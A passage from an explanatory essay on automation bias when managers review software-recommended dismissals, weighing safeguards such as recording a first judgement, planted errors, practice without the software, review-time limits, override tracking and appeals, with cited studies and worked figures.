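People may rely less on an AI if they record their own view before seeing its advice. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos (2021) had 199 people choose healthier ingredients for meals with an AI's help. Some had to make their own choice before seeing the AI's recommendation, wait for it, or ask for it. These designs reduced reliance on wrong advice compared with showing the recommendation and an explanation immediately, though participants tended to dislike the designs that helped most. In a smaller study,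 Fogliato and colleagues (2022) asked 19 veterinary radiologists to read X-rays with an AI's help. Those who recorded a provisional answer before seeing the AI's agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong.

So the measure can make people more independent without making them better at spotting mistakes. If it led the reviewer in the example to overturn 60% of the wrong recommendations and 6% of the right ones, she would prevent ten more wrongful dismissals but block 57 justified ones instead of 19. Still, it requires her to exercise her judgement in every case, and her first answers would show whether that judgement was getting worse over the years.

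Grant's first view would be of little use if he knew every name in front of him was on the list. Head office could send him 40 names in alphabetical order, half of them from the list, and tell him which ones those were after he had written a sentence about each name.

**Planted errors.** Airport security software inserts images of fictional weapons into X-rays of real bags, then tells screeners whether they noticed them. This helps counter a well-established tendency to miss rare targets. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner (2005) found that people searching images missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Wolfe and colleagues later found that short practice sessions with many targets and full feedback improved detection of rare targets afterwards.

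An employer could plant wrong recommendations in the same way, as long as it made sure that no letter went out. This would also reveal what share of mistakes a reviewer catches, which ordinary cases can't show. But a precise estimate would take a long time. A reviewer who caught 20 of 50 planted errors could plausibly have a true catch rate anywhere from about 26% to 54%, and at one planted error a week, Grant would need nearly a year to reach 50. He might also recognise an invented picker at once. And planted errors only test for the kinds of mistake their designer thought of, which may not include problems like heavy pet food.

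**Practice without the software.** Andreas Haslbeck and Hans-Jürgen Hoermann (2016) tested 126 airline pilots in a simulator and found that recent practice mattered more for manual flying than long experience. This supports the common advice to switch the automation off now and then, although the pilots who had practised less also flew different routes and aircraft, which may explain some of the difference. Grant could get similar practice by assessing ten pickers each month without the software's ranking.

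However, pilots get immediate feedback from flying, while a manager who practises alone may just repeat his habits. A second manager would help by assessing the same ten people and comparing reasons with the first, ideally after both had walked the aisles. They still wouldn't know who was right, but they would find out what each had overlooked. This would probably help Grant's successor, who has never worked without the list, more than Grant.

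**Limits on caseload.** A reviewer who spends two minutes on each of 1,000 cases needs about 33 hours, while one who spends half an hour on each needs 500. Suppose 50 of the cases are mistakes, and the extra time raises the share she catches from 40% to 60%. She would save ten more people, with about 47 extra hours of review for each, or £1,400 at £30 an hour. That is much less than a wrongly dismissed person loses, but an employer that can easily replace people may refuse to pay it, as Amazon Flex reportedly did. This is an argument for setting a minimum review time by law. Choosing that minimum is harder, because nobody has measured how much extra time improves the review of dismissals.

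**Tracking overrides.** Employers can easily count how often managers reject a recommendation, and a rate close to zero over thousands of cases should prompt questions. But the careful and careless reviewers in the table overturn almost the same share, even though the careful one is ten times better at finding mistakes. If head office praised managers for overturning 4%, some would reject a few recommendations at random to appear careful. The count becomes useful only when someone independent re-examines a random sample of both approved and rejected cases. Regulators could ask for the results, which would be better evidence than a description of the procedure.

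**Appeal to someone with authority.** Suppose 20 of the 30 wrongly dismissed people whom the careful reviewer missed appeal, and a senior manager rightly reinstates 12. One in ten of the 931 people correctly dismissed also appeal, adding 93 hearings, and about five of them succeed when they shouldn't. The company has held 113 hearings to find 12 mistakes, about nine for each, while the first reviewer had to read 50 files for each mistake she found. Appeals can be more efficient because the person most likely to know what went wrong comes forward with the missing fact.

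These figures are based on the assumption that most wrongly dismissed people appeal and that someone listens. The UK Labour Law Blog reports that Normandin, the Amazon Flex driver, got only a series of emails signed with different names and never had a live conversation. An employer should also hold the hearing before the dismissal where it can, so that the worker doesn't lose pay while waiting. If the employer then told Grant which of his decisions had failed and why, he would get some of the feedback that dismissals don't otherwise provide.

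An employer could ban software from recommending dismissals. Managers would keep practising their own judgement and could not blame a ranking for their choices, but the favouritism and inconsistency that formulas reduce would remain. The ban would also be hard to define, because a manager who looks at a productivity dashboard before choosing whom to dismiss has already let software influence the decision.

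A possible compromise is to reverse the order, so that Grant proposes a dismissal, gives his reasons and speaks to the worker before a program checks for problems. It could flag that everyone in Ruth's aisle was slow, or that he had kept three people with worse records. He would have to make the first judgement himself, and the program would supply the consistency he lacks. But if it rarely flagged anything, he might start to treat the lack of a flag as approval, and head office would need to check that he was still looking for mistakes himself rather than relying on the program.
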